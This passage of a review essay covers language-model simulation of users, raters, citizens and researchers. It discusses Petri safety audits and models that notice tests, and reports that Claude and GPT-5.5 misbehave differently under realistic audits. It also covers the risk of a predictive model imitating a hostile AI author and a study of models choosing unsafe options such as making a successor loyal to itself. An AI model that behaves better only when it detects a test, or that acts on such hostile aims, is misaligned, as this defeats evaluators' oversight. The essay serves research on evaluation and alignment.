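| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% | Zhou and colleagues |

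Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number immediately, whereas a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, while simulators politely tried something else. A developer relying on the most cooperative simulator would overestimate the agent's success rate by 14 percentage points. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the human participants were also playing a role and had no real problem, such as lost luggage, to be angry about.

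When Liu and colleagues replaced "a human user" with a more detailed persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, all three models they prompted disclosed personal information even less realistically. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They tried only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

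In a blind test, readers judged 72% of transcripts from *PersonaForge* (2026), a newer simulator, to be human, compared with 75% of real ones. This is encouraging, but there were only 16 transcripts of each kind, and the researchers had matched their length and formatting. Readers who see one transcript at a time also cannot tell whether the simulated users are too alike as a group.

### Base models as users

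In his doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues, like Dahiya, that training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at simulating people. He therefore recommends base models instead of the assistant models researchers have been using. He compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations.

One of his measures is perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a piece of text:

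perplexity = e^(average of −log probability of each token)

On real Reddit comments, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of about 13, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The tuned version had a perplexity of about 86. For Mistral-Small-24B, the figures were about 11 for the base version and 13 for the tuned version, so the damage from tuning varies greatly between models.

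In a travel-planning task, the simulated user had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the assistant opened by asking how the user was. The real person and the base model both replied that they were fine. The tuned model also asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

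Base models may not stick to the task. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, though it had an advantage because many of their test conversations came from its training data. But on the customer service tasks, which require the user to follow detailed instructions, it scored 62.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

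Kang proposes a compromise in which a base model writes several possible messages and a tuned model picks one without changing it. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety and reproduced the order in which people make requests and supply information better than either kind of model alone. However, Kang tested only the next message in a real conversation. In a fully simulated one, each odd message becomes part of the context for the next, so errors could accumulate.

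Kang also argues that unrealistic simulated users distort training, because an assistant learns to suit whoever gives the feedback. This is plausible, but he did not train an assistant in his experiments, so they do not show how much harm results.

### Whether a model notices the test

Safety tests also need to seem real to the model being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with the public. Petri, an automated testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, has an "auditor" model play the user and invent the results of any software the tested model tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these simulated conversations contribute to decisions about release.

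Researchers measure realism by showing a model one audit and one real conversation and asking which is real. If the model could not distinguish them, it would pick the audit half the time. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had copies of the tested model criticise the auditor's messages before the auditor sent them. This raised the share of audits that passed as real from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Outputs from the Claude models also expressed suspicion of a test less often.

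The models behaved differently in the more realistic audits. In ordinary audits, the simulated user often stated a harmful aim openly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the same kind of harm was part of routine work, the model went along with it more often. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because the realistic audits rarely included the dramatic situations that had led it to take drastic action. The scenarios and the level of suspicion changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

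Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between avoidable clues that a model is being tested, such as implausible user behaviour, and clues built into the scenario, such as giving the model unusual authority. Filtering out implausible behaviour and rewriting the scenarios together reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 47% in Claude models. Because these changes affected more than the user's messages, the reduction can't be attributed to more realistic users alone.

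*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes an experiment in which the auditor was given a base model that wrote realistic user messages. The share of opening messages that passed as real rose from 23% to 47%, but complete audits were no more convincing. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it still flagged the harmful subject matter and how tidily each story unfolded. The judge was a different model from the one under test, so the experiment did not measure whether the tested model became less suspicious.

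Developers can avoid inventing users by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. A detector classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Much of the difference between replays and conventional tests came from obvious features of the latter, such as exam-style questions, so it does not measure the effect of simulated users alone.

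A replay also stops after one reply. If the new model gives different advice from the old one, the recorded user's next message no longer fits, and only a simulated user can continue the conversation.

### Raters with different backgrounds

Developers also need people to judge a model's replies, for example to say which are unsafe. These ratings influence what training rewards and which failures count against a model. Because people from different backgrounds disagree, some researchers ask a model to rate replies as each kind of person would. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prompts the model to imagine having a stated gender, race, age and level of education.

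Simulated raters need to match how each group judges each reply, including how much its members disagree. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) drew different panels from a pool of real people who had rated AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other raters had marked as safe. A simulation that missed these differences could label those images safe for everyone.

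*AltRA-Test* (2026) examines whether models can replace human raters of chatbot safety. Four models passed when the researchers compared them with raters from the whole pool, but only one passed separately for all 13 demographic groups. Two of the others failed only for Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance, but the pooled comparison would have hidden any problem with a single group.

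The same data suggest that demographic prompts have limited value for this task. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 within demographic groups and was 0.20 across the whole pool, so raters who shared an age group or a race were not much more likely to agree than raters in general. A simulated panel whose ratings split neatly by race would misrepresent these raters even if its average for each race were right.

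*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that models given raters' demographics also had difficulty with conversations on which the real raters agreed little. The models' predictions were mostly no worse for minority groups than for majorities, a better result than studies of flattening in free-text answers would suggest.

A common way of scoring simulated raters can hide such difficulties. If 70 of 100 people rate a reply as safe and 30 rate it as unsafe, two people chosen at random agree about 58% of the time. A model that always rates the reply as safe agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time and with the majority label every time. It therefore seems more reliable than a human rater, although it never reproduces the rating given by the other 30 people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this problem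 in ratings of text about software, where pooled labels often made models appear to match or surpass people.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that researchers still usually compare simulated raters with a group's average or with individual ratings, not with the full spread of the group's ratings of the same text. The spread matters most when a few people consider a reply dangerous and everyone else sees nothing wrong with it.

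Simulated raters can also give scores that are too high. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate customer service conversations that the human participants had rated. Its overall scores were higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, and it greatly overestimated how human the agent seemed, although it rated task completion slightly lower than they did. Using an automatic check instead would not solve the problem, because people considered 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's own check to be successful.

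### Citizens who help to choose the rules

A company might want the public to help decide when its chatbot should refuse a request. Ordinary voting requires a fixed list of options, but the best option may not be on it. Language models can write new options and predict who would support them.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz, Parkes and colleagues (2023) developed a method with a mathematical guarantee of representation. People describe their opinions, and a language model produces a short list of statements to represent them. With n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people. A group is neglected if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their own assigned statement below that level. The method guarantees that no group of at least n/k people is neglected in this way.

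The proof assumes that the model can write suitable statements and correctly predict how people would rate them, which has to be tested empirically. In a trial on abortion policy with 100 Americans, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements. This is good evidence because real people judged the result.

A single statement written for a group can hide disagreement within the group. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up to the paper of the same name, prompts the model for one clear stance and instructs it not to list several viewpoints. The resulting statement may not represent someone who shares the group's conclusion but not its reasons.

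The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, relies less on simulation. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selects one. The members criticise that draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The system still has to predict each member's rankings accurately, but a member whose views it has misjudged can say so when criticising the draft.

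*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to act as digital representatives, which would take part in a discussion on a person's behalf. It reports that this is feasible in a consensus-finding task and suggests using simulated discussions to improve a procedure before real people use it.

Representing someone in this way requires the highest fidelity, because a discussion may produce proposals the person has never considered, and the representative has to respond to them for the person's own reasons. Tests of digital twins are discouraging, since having hundreds of a person's earlier answers did little to help models predict that person's responses to unfamiliar questions.

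### A minority that disappears

An invented example shows how a small error can change a decision. A company asks ten people to rate two rules for its chatbot from 0 to 10, and will adopt the rule with the higher average. Under the "doctor first" rule, the chatbot answers every health question by telling the user to see a doctor. Under the "information first" rule, it explains what it knows and then says when to see a doctor. Eight of the ten people are healthy. The other two have a long-term illness, already see doctors often, and would find the "doctor first" rule useless.

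| | Doctor first | Information first | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight healthy people | 7 each | 6 each | |
| Two people with a long-term illness | 0 each | 8 each | |
| Average of the real panel | 5.6 | 6.4 | Information first |
| Average of a simulated panel that gives everyone the healthy people's ratings | 7.0 | 6.0 | Doctor first |

The simulated panel gets 16 of the 20 ratings exactly right and has an individual accuracy of 0.91. It still chooses the wrong rule because all its errors concern the two people who feel most strongly.

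The effect depends on how the company counts opinions. If it asked only which rule each person preferred, "doctor first" would win by eight votes to two on the real panel and ten to none on the simulated one. Missing the minority would not change the outcome, although support for the rule would look unanimous. Under the method of Fish and colleagues, a list of five statements for ten people should not neglect any two who agree. If the model predicts that these two share everyone else's opinion, the list may meet this guarantee for the simulated panel but not for the real one.

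### Consultation without consent

The main argument for simulated consultation is that it could include more people, more often. Kang quotes prices of $18 to $61 an hour for recruiting participants online and about two cents an hour for simulating them, so an hour with one real person costs as much as 900 to 3,000 simulated hours. A company that could afford to consult the public once a year could consult a simulated public before every change. Kang adds that simulation can reach people who are ill, in prison or unwilling to cooperate, and that it cannot distress a participant or expose her private life.

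The objection to a simulated panel is that it represents people who were not consulted. Kang appeals to the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that requires respect for persons, including their informed consent. He argues that simulation infringes nobody's autonomy because no real person takes part. That may be true of an experiment, but a rule chosen by simulating prisoners' views applies to real prisoners, who never agreed to the simulation and cannot correct it. Simulating the answers of someone who refused to take a survey also overrides her choice.

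Liu and colleagues warn that simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups, and Kang accepts that researchers have to check whether a simulated population is fair. More faithful simulations would reduce this harm but would not replace consent, since even a perfect prediction of how a woman would vote does not give anyone permission to vote for her.

Consent is easier to obtain when the simulation starts from a real person. Participants in generative social choice and the Habermas Machine supply their own opinions for this purpose. A digital representative could also be acceptable if its owner had agreed to it, could see what it said, and could withdraw it at any time. But permission for one use does not automatically cover another. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and that permission did not extend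 to inferring from their conversations how they would vote on OpenAI's rules.

If a company would otherwise ignore prisoners, a panel of simulated prisoners may raise an objection that nobody at the company had thought of, which the company can then discuss with real prisoners. But as with simulated pilot studies, a lack of objections is weak evidence that real prisoners would have none, and the company would be wrong to report the panel's approval as the prisoners' own.

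## Simulated researchers and past moralities in alignment research

Simulated people could also do some of the research needed to make AI safe. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model predict what human safety researchers would write about a problem, instead of asking an AI assistant to solve it. They feared that a powerful assistant might have harmful aims, but thought text written only by humans was likely to be "fairly safe".

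The proposal treats the model as a pure predictor of documents, like a base model. The prompt presents the start of a document as if someone had really published it. The model infers what kind of world would contain such a document and predicts the rest. To get useful research, a user would describe a serious report by capable people, with details such as a date, a reliable website and endorsements from other experts. These details are only evidence about the author, and the user cannot make the model take it as given that the author is careful and human.

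Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a report imitating a hostile superintelligence could manipulate anyone who read it, so they did not rely on readers to catch a bad report. Instead, the prompt has to get the model to imitate the right author from the start.

### Which author the model infers

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that no single solution existed, which was a reasonable prediction of what an article with that title would say. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model imitated a different kind of author and introduced a report that claimed to present a full solution, although the model had no such solution.

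The author a model simulates may also be an AI. GPT-3.5 ended one article about the future of AI by attributing it to an "AI writer". Tuning may have made this attribution more likely, but Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem to grow as AI systems wrote more of the internet and got better at research. They compared it to chess, where an exceptionally strong game must have been played by people in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong one almost certainly came from a computer.

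Asking for better research can therefore change the author from a human to an AI:

odds of a hostile AI author = chance that a hostile AI exists and would write the paper ÷ chance that humans would write it

Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would plant whatever paper the user describes. If the user asks for a modest paper that humans have a 1 in 100 chance of writing this year, a human author is 100 times as likely as the hostile AI. If the user asks for a complete solution to alignment, which humans have a one in a million chance of writing this year, the hostile AI is 100 times as likely as a human author. This is dangerous as long as the model represents the possibility that a hostile AI exists, even if the model is not superintelligent and has never seen text by one.

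Hubinger and colleagues considered several remedies. A prompt could describe a world in which AI progress had stopped, for example because a nuclear war had set back civilisation but spared some safety researchers. This makes a future AI author less likely but does not rule out a hostile AI that already exists. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but if they missed any, the model could still learn to predict AI authors. They could also train the model only on text from a time when a hostile AI was less plausible. The result would resemble a period model, but it would know less about the systems it was supposed to make safe.

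The remaining option is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that the method cannot safely produce more than the best group of people could achieve in perhaps five years, but they hoped this would be enough to help align the next, more capable models.

Even within that limit, the model has to predict what people would write about a problem they have never solved. Digital twins did badly when the questions were unlike anything in a person's record. A simulated researcher can resemble any competent and honest author rather than a particular individual, but the research has to be correct. A model that cannot solve the problem can still write a plausible attempt, which readers may find hard to tell from a real solution.

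### How close an imitation has to be

There is a simple mathematical argument that a close enough imitation of a safe person is also safe. It uses total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

chance that the imitation does harm ≤ chance that the person does harm + distance between their outputs

The distance here compares everything the person might write in a given situation with everything the imitation might write. If it is zero, the imitation is exactly as safe as the person. But if a researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing something disastrous and the distance is 0.01, the formula guarantees only that the imitation's chance is at most about 1 in 100, or 1,000 times as high. The actual chance may be much lower. An average fidelity score guarantees even less, because an imitation could match nearly everything a person writes and be dangerous in the few cases where it differs.

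The argument also assumes that the person would be safe in the imitation's position. Someone who is trustworthy in her normal work might be less so if she could work a thousand times faster or run ten thousand copies of herself. The imitation must also behave much as she would in the situations where people use it, which may differ from those in its training text. Finally, the model must be predicting her, and not pursuing some other aim that happened to produce good predictions during training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this last condition would be easier to meet for prediction than for most other training goals, because prediction is so simple.

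Small errors can also build up over a long chain of reasoning. If an imitation has a 0.1% chance at each step of departing from what the researcher would write, the chance of at least one departure in 1,000 steps is 63%. After that, the imitation is continuing a document she would not have written, so its accuracy on her normal work is no longer a reliable guide to how closely it will match her.

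Most departures would be harmless, and an imitation that had learned to correct its mistakes, as people do, could recover from others. However, published papers usually leave out failed attempts, so they are a poor source for learning how researchers notice their mistakes. A human could check the work every few steps, which would limit the errors but give up some of the speed that makes the method attractive.

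Long chains also make the model more likely to predict an AI author. If a user feeds a year's worth of simulated research back into the model as though it had appeared overnight, that speed is good evidence that no human wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore preferred many short, separate runs to one long chain. But the risk can also accumulate across runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, a user should expect about one such report in every 100 runs.

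### Nine centuries of moral change

An AI that imitated people perfectly would also share their moral mistakes. If developers in 1700 had trained an AI on the opinions of their time, it might have gone on defending slavery to its users. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that current AI could entrench today's moral mistakes in the same way, a risk they call value lock-in. They proposed training AI to anticipate moral change and built a set of tests based on history.

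They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, early printed works and legal documents, nearly all of it in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two versions of Llama 3, a modern open model, on that century's text. One version had 8 billion parameters and the other 70 billion, which made 18 models in total. They then tuned the models on about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had classified as free of moral opinions and references to any particular period.

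Qiu and colleagues measured a model's values with 5,104 questions, such as whether a student who missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy. They summarised the answers as 19 numbers and compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions.

The models of each century stood in for its people in three tasks:

- **Follow.** An AI learns from the answers of each century's model in turn, and scores well if its values stay close to that century's.
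- **Predict.** The AI learns in the same way, but scores well if its values are close to those of later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The simulated people also learn from the AI's answers. The AI scores well if their values move towards those of later centuries.

The simplest method trained the AI on the current century's preferences. The others extrapolated from past changes, either along a straight line or along a curve. The straight-line rule is:

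predicted preference = current preference + (current preference − previous preference)

If the model of one century gives a preference of −1 (for the first of two answers) and the model of the next gives +1 (for the second), the rule predicts +3. The AI then trains on the second answer as if people preferred it three times as strongly as the later model indicates.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models tuned with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

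| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The AI that simply learned current preferences came closest to later values, so extrapolating did not help with prediction here. The curve did better only when the AI could influence the simulated people. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common training method, the curve did best on both Follow and Predict, partly because it was less likely to damage the AI's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues called all these results exploratory.

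The scores are also hard to interpret because cosine similarity can make different values look alike. Suppose one model scores 0.6 on loyalty and 0.4 on fairness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. They rank the two values in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.92. A useful baseline would be an AI whose values never changed. It might also score highly, so without that comparison we can't tell from the results how much any of the methods learned about moral change.

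### Old values or modern ones

The century models may not represent the values of their centuries very well. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before Qiu and colleagues trained it on older text, and Underwood and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism. Qiu and colleagues also had Mistral-7B clean the older text and translate older English into modern English, which removed many of the words that Febvre counted among an age's mental tools. One text dated 1269 is in modern English and includes a transcriber's note about italics.

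A sample answer shows the effect of this. When asked how God and the King are related, the larger thirteenth-century model replied, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This reads like a modern textbook, since a subject of Henry III would hardly have described his own king's authority as something that people in many monarchies believe in.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledged that the models had a limited ability to reflect historical values, and trained a second set to improve on them. The first set gave similar answers to questions about basic morality across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggested that basic morality has been fairly stable, but a shared modern starting point would produce the same result. The mix of sources also changed over time, so a difference between two centuries could partly come from comparing religious books with court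 decisions.

Period models avoid starting from a model trained on modern text. The Ranke-4B family has successive training cutoffs, so it could support a version of ProgressGym's tests over a few decades. It could not cover ProgressGym's full history, which begins in the thirteenth century, because far too little English text survives from that century to train a comparable model.

Better models would still not settle whether a change in values was progress. The Predict and Coevolve tasks give higher scores to values that resemble those of later centuries, so later values count as better by definition. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it makes no assumption about the direction of progress, but it is neutral only in that it does not specify what those later values should be.

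Moral views can change for the worse. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, Europeans built up the Atlantic slave trade and wrote many defences of it. ProgressGym measures how well an AI anticipates change, so an AI that learned from fifteenth-century text would earn a higher "progress" score for correctly predicting those defences. Anticipating change could help avoid lock-in, but people would still have to decide which changes to welcome. Qiu and colleagues also note that extrapolation has no obvious way to produce new moral concepts, which seem to have driven much past moral progress.

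### Forecasting with an early cutoff

Researchers can ask a period model about what happened after its training data ends. Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models* describes this as a way to test whether AI can forecast events and make discoveries.

 

Owain Evans, who coined the term "vintage" for such models, gives the example of a model trained up to 2019. Researchers could see whether the model predicted what would happen next as evidence about the pandemic accumulated. They could also test whether a model trained up to 1989 could reinvent the web. Evans warns that some leakage is unavoidable even if every document has the right date, because people are more likely to keep documents that later turn out to matter. For example, an archive from 1900 may overrepresent the papers that led to relativity, which would give a model a hint that physicists in 1900 did not have.

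Levine and colleagues want to find out whether a period model could come up with inventions from after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also ask, as Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has, whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Göttlich and colleagues mention forecasting elections as another purpose. These are all aims, and the talkie announcement reports no rediscovery of a later invention or theory.

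It does report how surprising talkie found almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter of English. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is consistent with the model knowing less about later decades, but it is not a forecast. A description of a moon landing may be surprising because of the event or because of unfamiliar words. Leakage may also have reduced the surprise for the 1930s and 1940s.

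In an article on the website Active History, Polay and colleagues object that the announcement makes claims about forecasting without providing the evidence other researchers would need to reproduce the experiment. Levine and colleagues do call it an early attempt and say they are developing better tests.

In a narrower study, *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) tested forecasts of whether company executives would say particular words on their next earnings call, which people can bet on at Kalshi, a prediction market. The forecasts used an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers instead of writing replies. The model was first trained on text from 1976 to 1995, and Vatsal then adapted it to transcripts of earnings calls up to 2023.

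On 70,231 bets about calls in 2025 and 2026, the model's Brier score was 2.7% better than that of a baseline that used only how often the word had come up before. Encoders trained on modern text did about as well. Combining the model's forecast with the market price a week before the call improved on the price's Brier score by 2.3%. The gains are small, but they came from predicting what specific people would say after the training data ended.

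Vatsal also measured how much a model's results are inflated when the test covers years included in its training text. The inflation was 5.5 times as large for FinBERT-Calls, a comparison model, as for the model trained on older text. A researcher who tested an ordinary model on past events could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would predict new ones. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which other researchers built to avoid this problem. They come in yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date.

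### Programming without computers

Because talkie's training text comes from before digital computers, Levine and colleagues could test whether a model can generalise to a subject it has never read about. They showed period models a few example Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The period models solved far fewer than models trained on the web, though the period models' results slowly improved with size.

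Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model could also find the right change by chance in 100 attempts. Knowing how often Talkie made the correct change, and whether it could reverse other operations, would help separate the two explanations.

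### The influence of writing about AI

Modern models are trained on a great deal of text about AI, including stories in which it turns against people. If a model predicts how an "AI assistant" would behave, those stories might influence its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. They then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of situations, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

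| Training text | Unsafe choices, main questions | Unsafe choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text and described situations like those in the main questions but not the other questions. Documents about good behaviour therefore had an effect beyond the situations they described, while documents about bad behaviour did not. Random choices would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text chose the safe action only slightly more often than chance, and adding the documents about bad behaviour brought it to about chance.

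Some of the difference remained after all four models received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on extra documents about good behaviour. The test used written questions with two options, so it measures what the models predict an AI would choose more directly than what the models would do in a long task.

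Hubinger and colleagues wanted to stop models from predicting AI authors. Tice and colleagues' results suggest giving models better examples of AI to predict instead. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* takes this further by putting the desired assistant's persona into the training text from the start and later linking it to the assistant's identity.

A period model could provide a different comparison, since its training text contains nothing about modern AI. Levine and colleagues hope that such models will show how much the web shapes the personas and behaviour of language models, but they have not reported a test of this. Talkie would be a less controlled comparison than the filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained, because its training text differs from the web in almost every respect. That text may also include stories about artificial beings that rebel, such as Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*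 (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (in English, 1923), in which robots wipe out humanity. Researchers would also have to use the base version of talkie, because Claude helped to train the tuned one.
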